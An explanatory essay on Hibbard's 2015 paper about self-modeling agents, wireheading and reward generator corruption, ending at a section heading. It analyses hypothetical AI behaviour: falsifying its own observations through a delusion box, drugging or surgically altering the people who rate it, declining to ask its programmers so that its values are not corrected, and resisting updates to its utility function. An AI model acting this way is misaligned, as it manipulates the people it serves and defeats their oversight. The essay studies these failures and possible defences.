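# Bill Hibbard's "Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption" (2015)

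## What is reward generator corruption, and how does it differ from self-delusion?

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) is a paper by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In it, he examines how to build a powerful AI that learns from human approval but has no reason to tamper with the people who give that approval. Hibbard presented the paper in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, at a workshop on AI and ethics held by the AAAI, the main American society for AI research. AAAI Press published it in the workshop's volume, edited by Toby Walsh.

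In the abstract, Hibbard claims that the equations of Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI can be adapted to define agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. He also claims that such agents can avoid a danger Hutter had pointed out, in which an AI increases its reward by corrupting the source of the reward. Hibbard places the paper in the context of his book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which covers both subjects at length and which he kept revising until November 2015. The equations and worked examples below come from the book.

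A reward generator is whatever produces an AI's reward, such as the score counter in a video game. In Hibbard's case it is people, whose judgements become the number that the AI acts to raise. Reward generator corruption means raising that number by altering its source, for example by changing people so that they are easier to please. In self-delusion, the agent leaves the source alone and falsifies its own observations. Writers sometimes call both "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. The difference matters in practice because a defence that works against self-delusion can leave the people who give the reward unprotected.

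### The agent and its score

Hibbard's agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o. The full sequence of actions and observations so far is the interaction history, h. An environment model ρ gives the probability ρ(o | ha) that the agent will observe o if it takes action a after history h. A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes a gain count for less the later it comes. Two equations combine these into a value:

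v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first equation defines the value of a history as its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second defines the value of an action, v(ha), as the average value of the histories that may follow it, weighted by their probability. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures, much as a chess program looks ahead through moves and replies. The agent then takes the action with the highest v(ha).

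The book illustrates expected value with an AI police officer watching a gunman aim at a victim. Hibbard assigns a value to each of nine outcomes, from 0 if both people die to 1 if neither is shot, and a probability to each outcome under each choice. Shooting at the gunman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the AI shoots. Assigning values to outcomes in this way defines a utility function, which can represent any preferences that cover every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles.

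Hutter's agent, AIXI, is a special case. Its utility is a reward number that arrives with each observation, and it predicts the future using every computer program that fits its history, weighting a program of n bits by 2^(−n). No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of learning from reward.

### The delusion box

If the reward is part of the observation, an agent that controls its observations also controls its reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. Each action consists of an ordinary act on the environment and a short program that the box runs on whatever the environment returns. The agent sees only the program's output.

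A reinforcement learning agent, whose utility is its reward, can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without it. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), so using the box is worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will therefore use it once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

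Ring and Orseau put three other agents through the same test. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to display the goal as reached. Another scores points for predicting its inputs, and it uses the box to feed itself something predictable. The third seeks knowledge, and it is the only agent that avoids constant use of the box, since it can learn less from a program it wrote itself than from the world outside. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are weaker than theorems. Hibbard did not adopt the knowledge-seeking agent as a solution, because its utility function is too specialised to represent human purposes and would not stop the agent from harming people in the course of its research.

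### Scoring the world instead of the senses

Hibbard's remedy, which Hibbard (2012) published in a paper on "model-based utility functions", is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world. The model contains hidden states that the agent never sees directly and has to infer. If q is the model and z a possible history of its hidden states, then

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

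where u_q scores the combination of h and z. The agent asks how probable each state of the world is, given everything it has seen, and takes the weighted average of the scores.

A toy world in the book shows why this removes the agent's incentive to use the delusion box. The world has a hidden switch, s, which is true or false. A clock in the world repeats a four-step cycle in which s keeps its value for three steps and is set by a fair coin flip on the fourth. The agent normally observes s, but it can overwrite its observation with any value, which is the toy version of the delusion box. At each step it bets on the next value of s, and its utility is 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong.

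An agent that keeps watching the switch is certain to win its bet on three steps out of four and wins half the time on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps overwriting its observation doesn't know the switch's position, so it wins half its bets and averages 0.5. Watching does better because the utility function scores the bet against the switch itself. If Hibbard had scored it against the *observation*, the agent could have overwritten the observation to match its bet every time and averaged 1.0. The agent can distinguish the switch from its observation because the observation returns to its earlier value when the overwriting stops, so something in the world must have stored that value.

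This example compares always watching with never watching. An agent that looked once per cycle, just after the coin flip, would also average 0.875, so it would neither lose nor gain by deluding itself for the rest of the cycle. A companion example in the book uses a world that has a one per cent chance of departing from its pattern at every step, so each missed observation puts the agent at a slight disadvantage. Hibbard concedes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with a finished model would have no further need to observe, but he answers that the real universe is never perfectly predictable.

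The second condition is that the designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description must match something in the learned model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which works only if the agent develops concepts of John Smith and of health. Hibbard accepts that this condition will not hold in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to hold for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

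### When the judges are part of the world

Hibbard thinks human values are too complex to write down as a list of rules, so designers will have to rely on something like people's own reports of how satisfied they are. In the first version of his design, the agent imagines a possible future and asks its model of each person living in that future for a satisfaction rating between 0 and 1. The average rating is the utility of that future.

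The agent can raise that average by making people's lives better or by changing the people themselves. If honest help would bring a rating of 0.8, and brain surgery would fix the rating at 1 permanently, the agent will choose the surgery, according to the equations. It accurately observes that the patient is now delighted with everything, and the model-based utility function counts that delight. The 2012 remedy doesn't prevent this, because it gives the agent a reason to observe the world accurately, which an agent that plans to alter people also needs to do. A better world model makes the problem worse, since it better predicts how people respond to drugs, flattery or fear.

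Hutter had raised this problem in his 2005 book on universal AI. According to Hibbard, Hutter considered that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might increase the reward by manipulating or threatening them. A drawing in Hibbard's own book shows an AI earning its reward by doing useful work for a man, then performing brain surgery on him so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard listed self-delusion and reward generator corruption as separate problems and said that any design for powerful AI should explain how it avoids each.

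Hibbard's favourite argument for model-based utility is his explanation, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), of why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that as an addict he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. The argument requires an accurate forecast and someone to judge it by present values. The 2012 utility function supplies the forecast, but when utility is based on human ratings, the judges are people in the future, after the agent has had a chance to influence them. Hibbard's later "three-argument" utility function is meant to have outcomes judged by people as they are at a time the designers choose.

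### The 2001 proposal and the dispute with Yudkowsky

Hibbard came to this problem partly through his own 2001 article, "Super-intelligent machines", which proposed giving AI an innate "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not.

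Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, attacked the idea for years. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers an early version of his criticism in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky objected that a pleasure drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the goal, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that the system would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn to connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, and to connect drug addiction with misery. He wrote that he takes pleasure in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it never occurs to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This reply is weak because it describes what a decent person would make of the goal but gives no reason why a machine rewarded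 for the sound would do the same.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used the 2001 passage in a draft book chapter and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the AI's cleverness was not the issue. Elsewhere in the exchange, he wrote that the AI could tell the two apart, but the question was whether it would *classify* them as its makers hoped. The examples that people label for training fit many different concepts, and an AI trained without any molecular smileys might well count one as a smile.

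In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) conceded some points. He disavowed the hard-wiring and preferred a 2004 scheme in which the AI keeps relearning what happiness is, guided by human agreement, but he kept long-term human happiness as the basic reward. He argued that because people broadly agree on what counts as a human, an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had also begun to think about perverse incentives, and wanted the AI to score dead people as maximally unhappy so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people.

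In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the revision changed nothing, because an AI rewarded for human agreement could mass-produce things that say yes. He also raised an objection that does not depend on classification. Even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile, he argued, would wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it was strong enough.

This last objection and the euphoride of 2003 are both cases of reward generator corruption, a problem Hibbard eventually conceded. In the book he quotes his 2001 proposal and says it is open to the corruption Hutter described, and that it may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. He credits Hutter and the theorist Daniel Dewey for the point. His concession does not cover the smiley faces. His later design still relies on statistical learning to capture what people value, so Yudkowsky's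 worry about classification applies to it too.

Two of Hibbard's earlier conference papers led to the 2015 workshop paper. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, for the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-12), split the AI into a first stage that only learns a model of the world and its people, and a second stage that acts. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, for AGI-14, introduced an agent that learns to predict its own future value, in part so that it could judge how valuable extra computing power would be to it. The 2015 paper uses that agent to guard against the corruption of its human judges.

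## How does a self-modeling agent choose its actions?

Hibbard's basic agent plans ahead, valuing each action by following a tree of possible futures. Hibbard pointed out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) that this method cannot calculate the value of a faster computer. No real agent has the resources to follow the whole tree, or to find the best model of a long history, because the computation needed to find that model grows exponentially with the history's length. A real agent computes approximations, and more hardware would improve them. To learn by planning how much they would improve, the agent would have to work out on its present hardware what it would decide on better hardware, and the environment would keep changing while it did so.

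The planning equations also assume that the agent will take the best available action at every future step. As a result, they don't account for how extra computing power could improve the agent's choices or how damage to its reasoning could make them worse.

Hibbard instead has the agent look back at what followed each of its past actions, score each action, and learn to predict the scores. If its results improved after earlier upgrades, it can predict, without simulating the improved agent, that another upgrade will help. Hibbard uses chess as an example. A 2013 study by D. R. Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its rating, so a programmer can estimate how well a deeper-searching version will play before building it.

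### From past scores to the next action

Suppose the agent has reached time t. It gives each past action i an observed value:

ov(i) = [sum over j from i to t of γ^(j−i) · u(h_j)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here h_j is the history up to step j, and u and γ are the utility function and the discount, as before. The numerator adds up the discounted utilities from the action onward. This sum has twenty-one terms for an action taken twenty steps ago and only one for the latest action, so without a correction old actions would look better just for being old. Dividing by the denominator corrects for this by scaling each sum up to what it would be if utility continued forever at the same discounted average.

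The agent rounds these scores to a finite set of numbers and writes each one into its history next to the observation from that step. Call the expanded history h′. The agent then looks for the program q that maximises

P(h′ | q) · 2^(−n)

where n is the length of q in bits and P(h′ | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations and scores in h′, given the agent's actions. A simple case from Hibbard's book shows how this probability works. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A longer program may fit the sequence better, but each extra bit halves its weight.

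The winning program is a model of the world and of the agent's own scoring. The agent uses it to predict the score of each action it could take next:

v(ha) = sum over r of ρ(ov = r | h′a) · r

The agent takes the action with the highest expected score. It looks ahead only to the next action, so it doesn't need to assume anything about what kind of machine it will be later.

Hibbard recommends computing the agent's utility function from its world model. This can create a circular dependency, because the scores depend on the utility function, which depends on the model, which depends on the scores. Hibbard avoids this circularity by computing utility from a model that the agent learned at an earlier time step.

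### What an upgrade is worth

For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent's utility is 0.4 per step on its old hardware. An upgrade takes effect one step after the agent chooses it and raises the utility to 0.8 per step. The agent computes the scores two steps after the upgrade.

| Action | Utilities from that step on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action, no upgrade follows | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.80 |
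| Upgrade | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary action one step before the upgrade | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary action two steps before the upgrade | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.88 |

For the upgrade, the discounted sum is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0, and dividing by 1 − 0.125 gives about 1.14. A steady utility of 0.4 scores 0.8 over any number of steps. The agent can therefore learn that upgrading is better than carrying on without it, without working out what its upgraded self would do.

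The agent scores recent actions using very little data. At the upgrade, it has seen only the first utility of 0.4, so the upgrade scores 0.8, the same as doing nothing special. The score rises to 1.07 a step later, then to 1.14, and approaches 1.2. If installing the hardware had cut utility to 0.2 for one step, the upgrade would at first have scored 0.4, worse than doing nothing special. Hibbard's equations treat these unfinished scores the same as scores based on a long record.

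Actions before the upgrade also get some of the credit for it. The action one step earlier did nothing to bring about the upgrade, yet it scores 0.96 instead of 0.8. When γ is 0.5, this undeserved credit halves with each step back, but an agent needs a γ close to 1 to give much weight to the distant future. When γ is 0.99, an action ten steps before the upgrade would eventually receive about 90 per cent of the upgrade's extra credit. The agent can correct the error only by seeing the same ordinary actions many times without an upgrade after them, and by seeing more than one upgrade.

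In his book, Hibbard addresses this with a training period. After the agent has learned a model of the world, its designers make it undergo various upgrades and kinds of damage, and make it protect itself, so that it learns how each affects its scores. It may choose its own actions only after this training. The trials can't cover everything. An agent that has experienced small upgrades has to extrapolate to a very large one, and no agent can learn from damage that destroys it, since it would no longer exist to compute the score.

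### Steps the agent did not choose

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the design with Hibbard at Hibbard's poster in January 2015. Fallenstein understood it as a version of AIXI with limited resources, suited to some kinds of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the result of a calculation one has not run). In Fallenstein's example, a model far too small to simulate a world containing the agent could still predict that buying hardware will raise the agent's score. Hibbard (2015) agreed in reply that this was one of the problems he had in mind, and added that the framework was also meant to remove an "inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition".

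The inconsistency arises when designers build steps into an agent that do not serve its present utility function. For instance, Hibbard's agents relearn their world model as evidence comes in and recompute their utility function from the updated model. An agent that maximises its *present* utility function may calculate that the recomputed function will make it act differently later, with worse results by its present standard, and so have a reason to delete the update. In another example, from Hibbard's book, an agent that must maximise utility within constraints looks for actions that remove them.

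Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied one form of the problem, in which agents learn their values from people and may manipulate what they are taught. In his example, an agent considers it equally likely that baking cakes is right or that causing deaths is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. It already expects the answer "cake". If it asks, it will come to value only cake and will bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, for a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent chooses not to ask because that gives the higher utility.

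Hibbard thinks a self-modeling agent avoids this kind of conflict because its self-model predicts the output of the whole valuing procedure, including the step that updates the utility function. As he told Muehlhauser, the "special" steps become part of the value function that the agent learns and uses to choose its next action, so no step remains outside it for the agent to resist.

We can test this argument on Armstrong's example by supposing that a self-modeling agent faces the same choice and has enough experience to predict its scores correctly. In the version in Hibbard's book, the agent scores an action and its consequences by the utility function it had just before the action. If the agent asks and then bakes a cake, the cake scores 0.5 by its earlier, undecided values. If it doesn't ask, the three deaths score 1.5 by those same values. If Hibbard had instead made the agent score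 past actions by its latest values, the cake would score 1, which is still less than 1.5. The agent will therefore avoid asking under both rules.

Learning the valuing procedure therefore doesn't remove the agent's motive to interfere with it. Hibbard is right that the agent no longer plans with one fixed utility function while its definition replaces that function with another. But it still compares futures in which its values change with futures in which they stay the same, and picks whichever has the higher predicted score. The agent may be safe for a time, because until it has seen an update fail, it has no data from which to learn that blocking updates leads to higher scores.

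Elsewhere in the book, Hibbard makes the more modest claim that the consistency of the design makes the agent less likely to tamper with its own definition. He concedes that he has no proof that the agent will keep to its designers' intentions as it evolves. He would not give the agent any action that directly rewrites its program. He accepts that no simple filter could catch indirect methods, such as building a second agent to do the rewriting, so he relies on the agent having no motive to use them.

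Armstrong proposes two remedies that target the motive itself. The first is a condition on how the agent learns. Given any fact, no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to a utility function being the right one. The agent can still find out which function is right by asking, but it can't gain by steering the answer. The second is an "indifferent" agent, which fully pursues its old values until they are changed and its new values afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change. Hibbard's equations include neither safeguard.

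### The Atari player

Hibbard drew confidence from a system DeepMind published in 2013, which learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen and the score. According to Hibbard, it beat earlier learning programs on six of the games and the best human players on three. The system learned v(ha), the expected score after each possible move, and took the move with the highest value, without building a model of each game to look ahead. Hibbard called self-modeling agents the formal counterpart of such systems.

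The comparison supports Hibbard's view that a machine can learn useful values without planning. It is weaker evidence about upgrades, because no move in an Atari game changes the computer that runs the player. The Atari player also didn't have to handle changing values, since its reward was always the game score.

The book also gives the agent a special action that picks one of its ordinary actions at random, because a rival with more computing power could otherwise learn to predict its moves and beat it. The self-model records only the decision to choose at random, so the agent learns when being unpredictable helps.

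### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya, Marcus Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a similar agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour as well as the world's. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses about its environment, but it also keeps one about its own policy, the rule by which it acts. It values an action by predicting the reward that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it expects itself to. It takes the action with the highest value and updates its hypotheses about its policy to reflect that choice. Predicting its own behaviour replaces AIXI's search through all its possible future actions.

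Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the value Self-AIXI achieves and the value AIXI would achieve shrinks to zero over time. They assumed that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses about the world and that the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses about itself. They also assumed that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its shortfall from the best possible value isn't much larger after actions it rarely takes than after its usual ones. They conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition. In experiments, a simplified Self-AIXI did better than a simplified AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

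Later work exposed gaps in the proof. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, noted that Catt and colleagues had not constructed any set of policies that contains the agent's own. They built one using a "reflective oracle", a theoretical device that lets programs make consistent predictions about programs that use the same device. They did not address the off-policy condition beyond noting that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) then gave a computable environment in which Self-AIXI, under one weighting of the hypotheses, does not converge to AIXI.

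An agent that predicts its own behavior could get stuck with a wrong prediction. Suppose a large reward requires two unusual actions in a row. If the agent expects not to take the second, it has no reason to take the first, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct its expectation. Hibbard's agent could fail in the same way with an upgrade that is useful only if the agent then does something new with it.

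Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the result by making Self-AIXI take a random action at a small fixed rate. They proved that this version comes within a chosen margin of the best possible performance, without the off-policy condition. They also introduced AIQI, an agent closer to Hibbard's. AIQI has no model of the environment. It directly predicts its own future discounted reward, learning from the rewards that followed its past actions. It writes scores into its history only at regular intervals, far enough apart that each score is complete before the agent uses it. AIQI also comes within a chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided that it keeps exploring at random and that its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards.

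None of these proofs covers Hibbard's agent. It learns from unfinished scores, uses the most probable program instead of a weighted mixture, and has no built-in exploration after training. Its utility function changes as it learns, whereas the theorems concern rewards supplied by the environment. The theorems also assume ideal learners with unlimited computing power, so they don't cover the value of an upgrade.

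Hibbard's forced trials raise another problem. If designers impose an agent's early upgrades, the agent would be learning from actions that its own policy did not choose. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail when it learns from another policy's actions, because it learns what those actions were worth under that policy and not under its own.

Even a complete proof that an agent converges to AIXI would not show that the agent is safe for the people who reward it, because AIXI itself has a motive to corrupt the source of its reward.

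## How does the design stop the agent from changing the people who judge it?

Hibbard chooses which people judge a possible future so that the agent can't gain by altering them. He also gives a score of 0 to past actions that seem to have made people easier to please. Both defences rely on simulated people inside the agent's model of the world, so the agent needs a good model before it starts to act.

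### Simulated judges

An agent normally learns what its actions do by trying them, which is dangerous if it is powerful and doesn't yet know what people value. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* therefore splits the work between two agents. The first only observes, learning from the actions of many simpler AI systems that each talk with one person. These systems don't communicate with one another, so none can build a picture of the whole society. The first agent observes these conversations, and people's interactions with each other and with physical objects, for a period the designers set, then reports the most probable model.

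Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately. The history the model has to fit is already complete when the agent reports, so a false report can't improve the fit, and the agent doesn't predict how people will use its report. The second agent uses the model to act in the world. In the book, the self-modeling agent can be this second agent.

The second agent learns what people value by asking the simulated people for their ratings in ordinary language. The model is probabilistic, so a simulated person may give different answers to the same question. The agent averages these answers, weighting each by its probability. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children.

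Hibbard thinks people can't write down their values accurately, and he cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Simulated people can also rate far more situations than anyone would think to write about. The designers don't need to understand how the model represents a person, as long as the simulated person answers as the real one would.

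Ratings are limited to between 0 and 1, so each person has the same maximum influence, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote". A plain average could let small gains for many contented people outweigh the misery of a few. Hibbard considers a rule based on the ideas of the political philosopher John Rawls, under which the agent would try to raise only the lowest rating. He rejects it partly because one inconsolable person could then make every future look equally bad. As a compromise, he applies a function to each rating that rises more steeply at the low end, so the agent gains more by helping dissatisfied people. The examples below omit this function.

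### Judges from another time

In Hibbard's first version, people living in the imagined future rated their own lives, so the agent could do well by operating on them. His repair is a utility function with three arguments:

u(h_m, h_x, h′)

The agent learns its world model from the history h_m. The judges rate a possible history h′ using the values they hold at the end of h_x. If h_x ends today, surgery tomorrow to make people content can't change the values behind the ratings. People today who would rate honest help at 0.8 might give 0.1 to a world where surgery has made people content, even if those people would be delighted with it.

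The agent runs two copies of its world model so that a person from one time can judge a later one. One copy contains the simulated judge at the earlier time, and the other has reached the end of the possible future. The agent connects the copies so that the judge can explore that future through pictures and sound, controlling the view, before rating it.

Hibbard conceded in 2012 that seeing a future is not the same as living in it. In the book he answers that a visitor could learn much about people's health, freedom and happiness, and that people as a whole would give visible catastrophes low ratings. Harmful futures that look good are a harder problem. The judge sees only a short interval at the end of h′, so if the agent operated on everyone years earlier, the judge may find healthy, cheerful people and no sign of the surgery. The agent would then get a high rating for corrupting others,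 even though it had not corrupted this judge.

Hibbard counts only the ratings of people alive at the end of h_m, so that the agent has no motive to create new, easily pleased people. If any of them are dead at the time of judging, their rating is set to 0, the lowest possible, as in his 2006 proposal.

### Fixed or updated judges

Nothing the agent does later can corrupt judges taken from a single date, but their values become outdated. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world now. He expects people to become richer, healthier and better educated. The judges therefore have to change too, because he thinks an AI that serves people's old values is a bigger risk than one whose utility function changes.

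The self-modeling agent scores its past actions in hindsight, so Hibbard must choose whose values each score uses. He considers two possibilities. In the first, the people of a single date judge every past action, and the agent's program moves that date forward as time passes. The agent can't learn that some actions lead to friendlier judges, because all its actions have the same judges. But it learns to pursue the values of one date, and its program then replaces them with the values of a later date. This is the conflict between utility function and definition again, so the agent may try to stop the updates.

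In the other option, the people alive just before each action judge that action. The agent therefore learns a procedure in which the judges change, and Hibbard believes this removes the conflict. But he says the option gives the agent an incentive to modify people.

It is not obvious where that incentive comes from. If the agent drugs everyone at step 50, the people of step 49 judge that action, and the drug can't affect them. It can raise scores only from step 51 onward. The agent chooses each action by that action's own predicted score, so if its predictions are accurate, it has no reason to give the first dose to raise later scores. Hibbard refers back to his first version here, but in that version the judges lived after the action.

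The agent does have an incentive to drug people if it fails to distinguish the first dose from later ones. Suppose the discount, γ, is 0.5, so that a steady rating of r gives a score of 2r. Sober people rate life under the drug at 0.2, so the first dose scores 0.4. Drugged people rate it at 1.0, so each later dose scores 2.0. The average over ten doses is (0.4 + 9 × 2.0)/10 = 1.84. Honest help with a steady rating of 0.6 scores only 1.2, so an agent that treats all doses alike will prefer the drug. The agent could also corrupt people gradually, through changes so slight that people accept each one and, once changed, judge the next.

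### The filter

Hibbard keeps the updated judges and adds a test that the self-modeling agent of Hibbard's 2014 paper did not have. For each past action i, the agent takes everything that has happened from that action up to the present, t, and scores it twice. People from just before the action supply the ratings for one score, and people from some later time n supply them for the other. The difference is

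δ(i−1, n) = score by people at time n − score by people at time i−1

Both scores cover the same events, with the same discounting, and use the world model the agent had just before the action, so that later improvements to the model don't look like changes in people. A positive δ means people have come to like the same events better.

The agent calculates δ for every n from i to t. Its designers must choose one of three conditions for the action to meet:

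- Condition 1: δ is never above 0.
- Condition 2: the sum of all the δs is at most 0.
- Condition 3: the sum of (n − i + 1) · δ(i−1, n) is at most 0, which gives later times more weight.

If the action meets the chosen condition, it keeps the score the earlier people gave it. If it doesn't, its score is 0, the lowest possible.

Hibbard describes Condition 3 as a test of the slope of a regression line fitted to the δs. An ordinary regression line can start at any height, but his formula is for a line that must pass through zero at the moment before the action, where δ is zero by definition. If an operation raised δ to 0.5 at once and kept it there, an ordinary line would be flat and the operation would pass, but Hibbard's line would slope upward and the operation would fail.

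The conditions can disagree about actions whose effects change over time:

| δ after one, two and three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6, −0.2, −0.3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| −0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

In the second row, people are briefly enthusiastic about the action and then regret it, but the action still meets Condition 3 because the regret comes later. In the third row, people dislike the action at first and then increasingly approve of it, but Condition 2 doesn't capture the growing approval because of the early dislike. Condition 1 is the strictest, since any action that meets it also meets the other two. Hibbard doesn't say which one designers should choose.

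This example uses γ = 0.5 and three steps. A rating of 0.6 at every step gives (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15)/0.875 = 1.2. The example assumes that any change in people is complete by the first step and lasts, so all three conditions give the same result.

| Action | Rating by earlier people | Rating by later people | Score if later people judge | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
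| Altering people | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Schooling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

If the altered people judged, the agent would prefer altering people to helping them. With the filter, δ is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the alteration scores 0. Even without the filter, the alteration would lose to helping because the earlier people give it only 0.4, so using them as the judges is enough to prevent a single act of corruption.

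The filter matters more for gradual corruption, because every small step that makes people easier to please now scores 0. It does little about the repeated doses. The first dose's score falls from 0.4 to 0, but people are already drugged both before and after each later dose, so δ is 0 and the dose keeps its score of 2.0. The average over ten doses falls only from 1.84 to 1.80. An agent that couldn't tell the doses apart would still choose the drug. It would also have reason to keep drugging a population that somebody else had drugged first.

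### Schooling

The last row of the table is a serious problem for Hibbard because he wants the agent to educate people. He names education and the reduction of poverty as major causes of change in human values, and he expects an AI driven by those values to provide both. But if schooling leads people to rate the same events at 0.7 instead of 0.5, it scores 0, just like brain surgery. Suppose the agent could close the school instead, without changing people's values, and people before the closure would rate it at 0.3. Closing the school would score 0.6, so the agent would close it.

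Hibbard could reply that educated people may be harder to please. If they rated the same events at 0.4, δ would be negative and schooling would keep its score of 1.0. His book gives this some support, since he expects better lives to bring "sharper distinctions" between desirable and undesirable outcomes. But people who draw sharper distinctions should rate good outcomes higher as well as bad outcomes lower. Schooling would then pass when the people it educated were disappointed with its results, and fail when they were pleased. I don't see a way around this within the three conditions, since they depend only on whether ratings went up, not on why.

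### Other causes and new methods

Hibbard calls δ a measure of the increase in value "attributable to modification of human values" by the action, but the formula compares people before and after the action, regardless of what changed them. If a religious revival makes people more content with the same events, δ rises for actions the agent took before the revival, including honest help. Under Condition 1, those actions all score 0, so the agent can no longer learn from them which actions were good. For an agent that plans ahead, Hibbard gives a harsher version, in which one failed action sets the utility of the whole history to 0. As long as that action fails the condition, the agent has no reason to prefer any future to another.

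Unrelated changes can also hide corruption. Suppose slow manipulation raises the ratings of living people from 0.60 to 0.65 while a tenth of the original judges die of old age. The dead count as 0, so the later average is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. This is below 0.60, so the manipulation passes the filter. Hibbard says the filter also covers the creation of new people who are easier to please, but both scores in δ count only people from before the action, so they leave out the new people's ratings.

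Errors in the ratings can also make the filter reject honest help. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the three-argument function would be "very complex to compute", and the filter multiplies the work. For a history of 1,000 steps, covering every combination of action, judging time and event takes about 334 million ratings from each simulated person. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to approximate, for instance by sampling. But honest help that leaves people unchanged has a true δ of exactly 0, which is the limit, so even a small upward error puts it over. If errors are as often upward as downward, such help will fail Condition 2 about half the time. It will fail Condition 1 even more often, because a single upward error is enough. Rounding the scores would remove only the smallest errors.

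The agent also has to recognise an action as manipulation before taking it. It learns from the scores of past actions, so it can avoid a new method of manipulation only if the method resembles one that has already scored 0. Hibbard doesn't include manipulation among the actions the agent is forced to try during training. To provide examples of it, designers would have to let the agent manipulate somebody or rely on a simulation.

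The filter may miss a new method even after the agent has used it. The agent calculates δ with its world model from before the action, and that model has to predict how people behave under, for example, a drug that nobody had taken when the agent learned the model. If the model predicts that they will behave like ordinary people, δ stays at 0. A method that takes years to change people's values also keeps its full score for those years. Even if the agent eventually gives the action a 0, the altered people will by then be judging what it does next.

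## What have proofs, later theory and experiments shown about this kind of defence?

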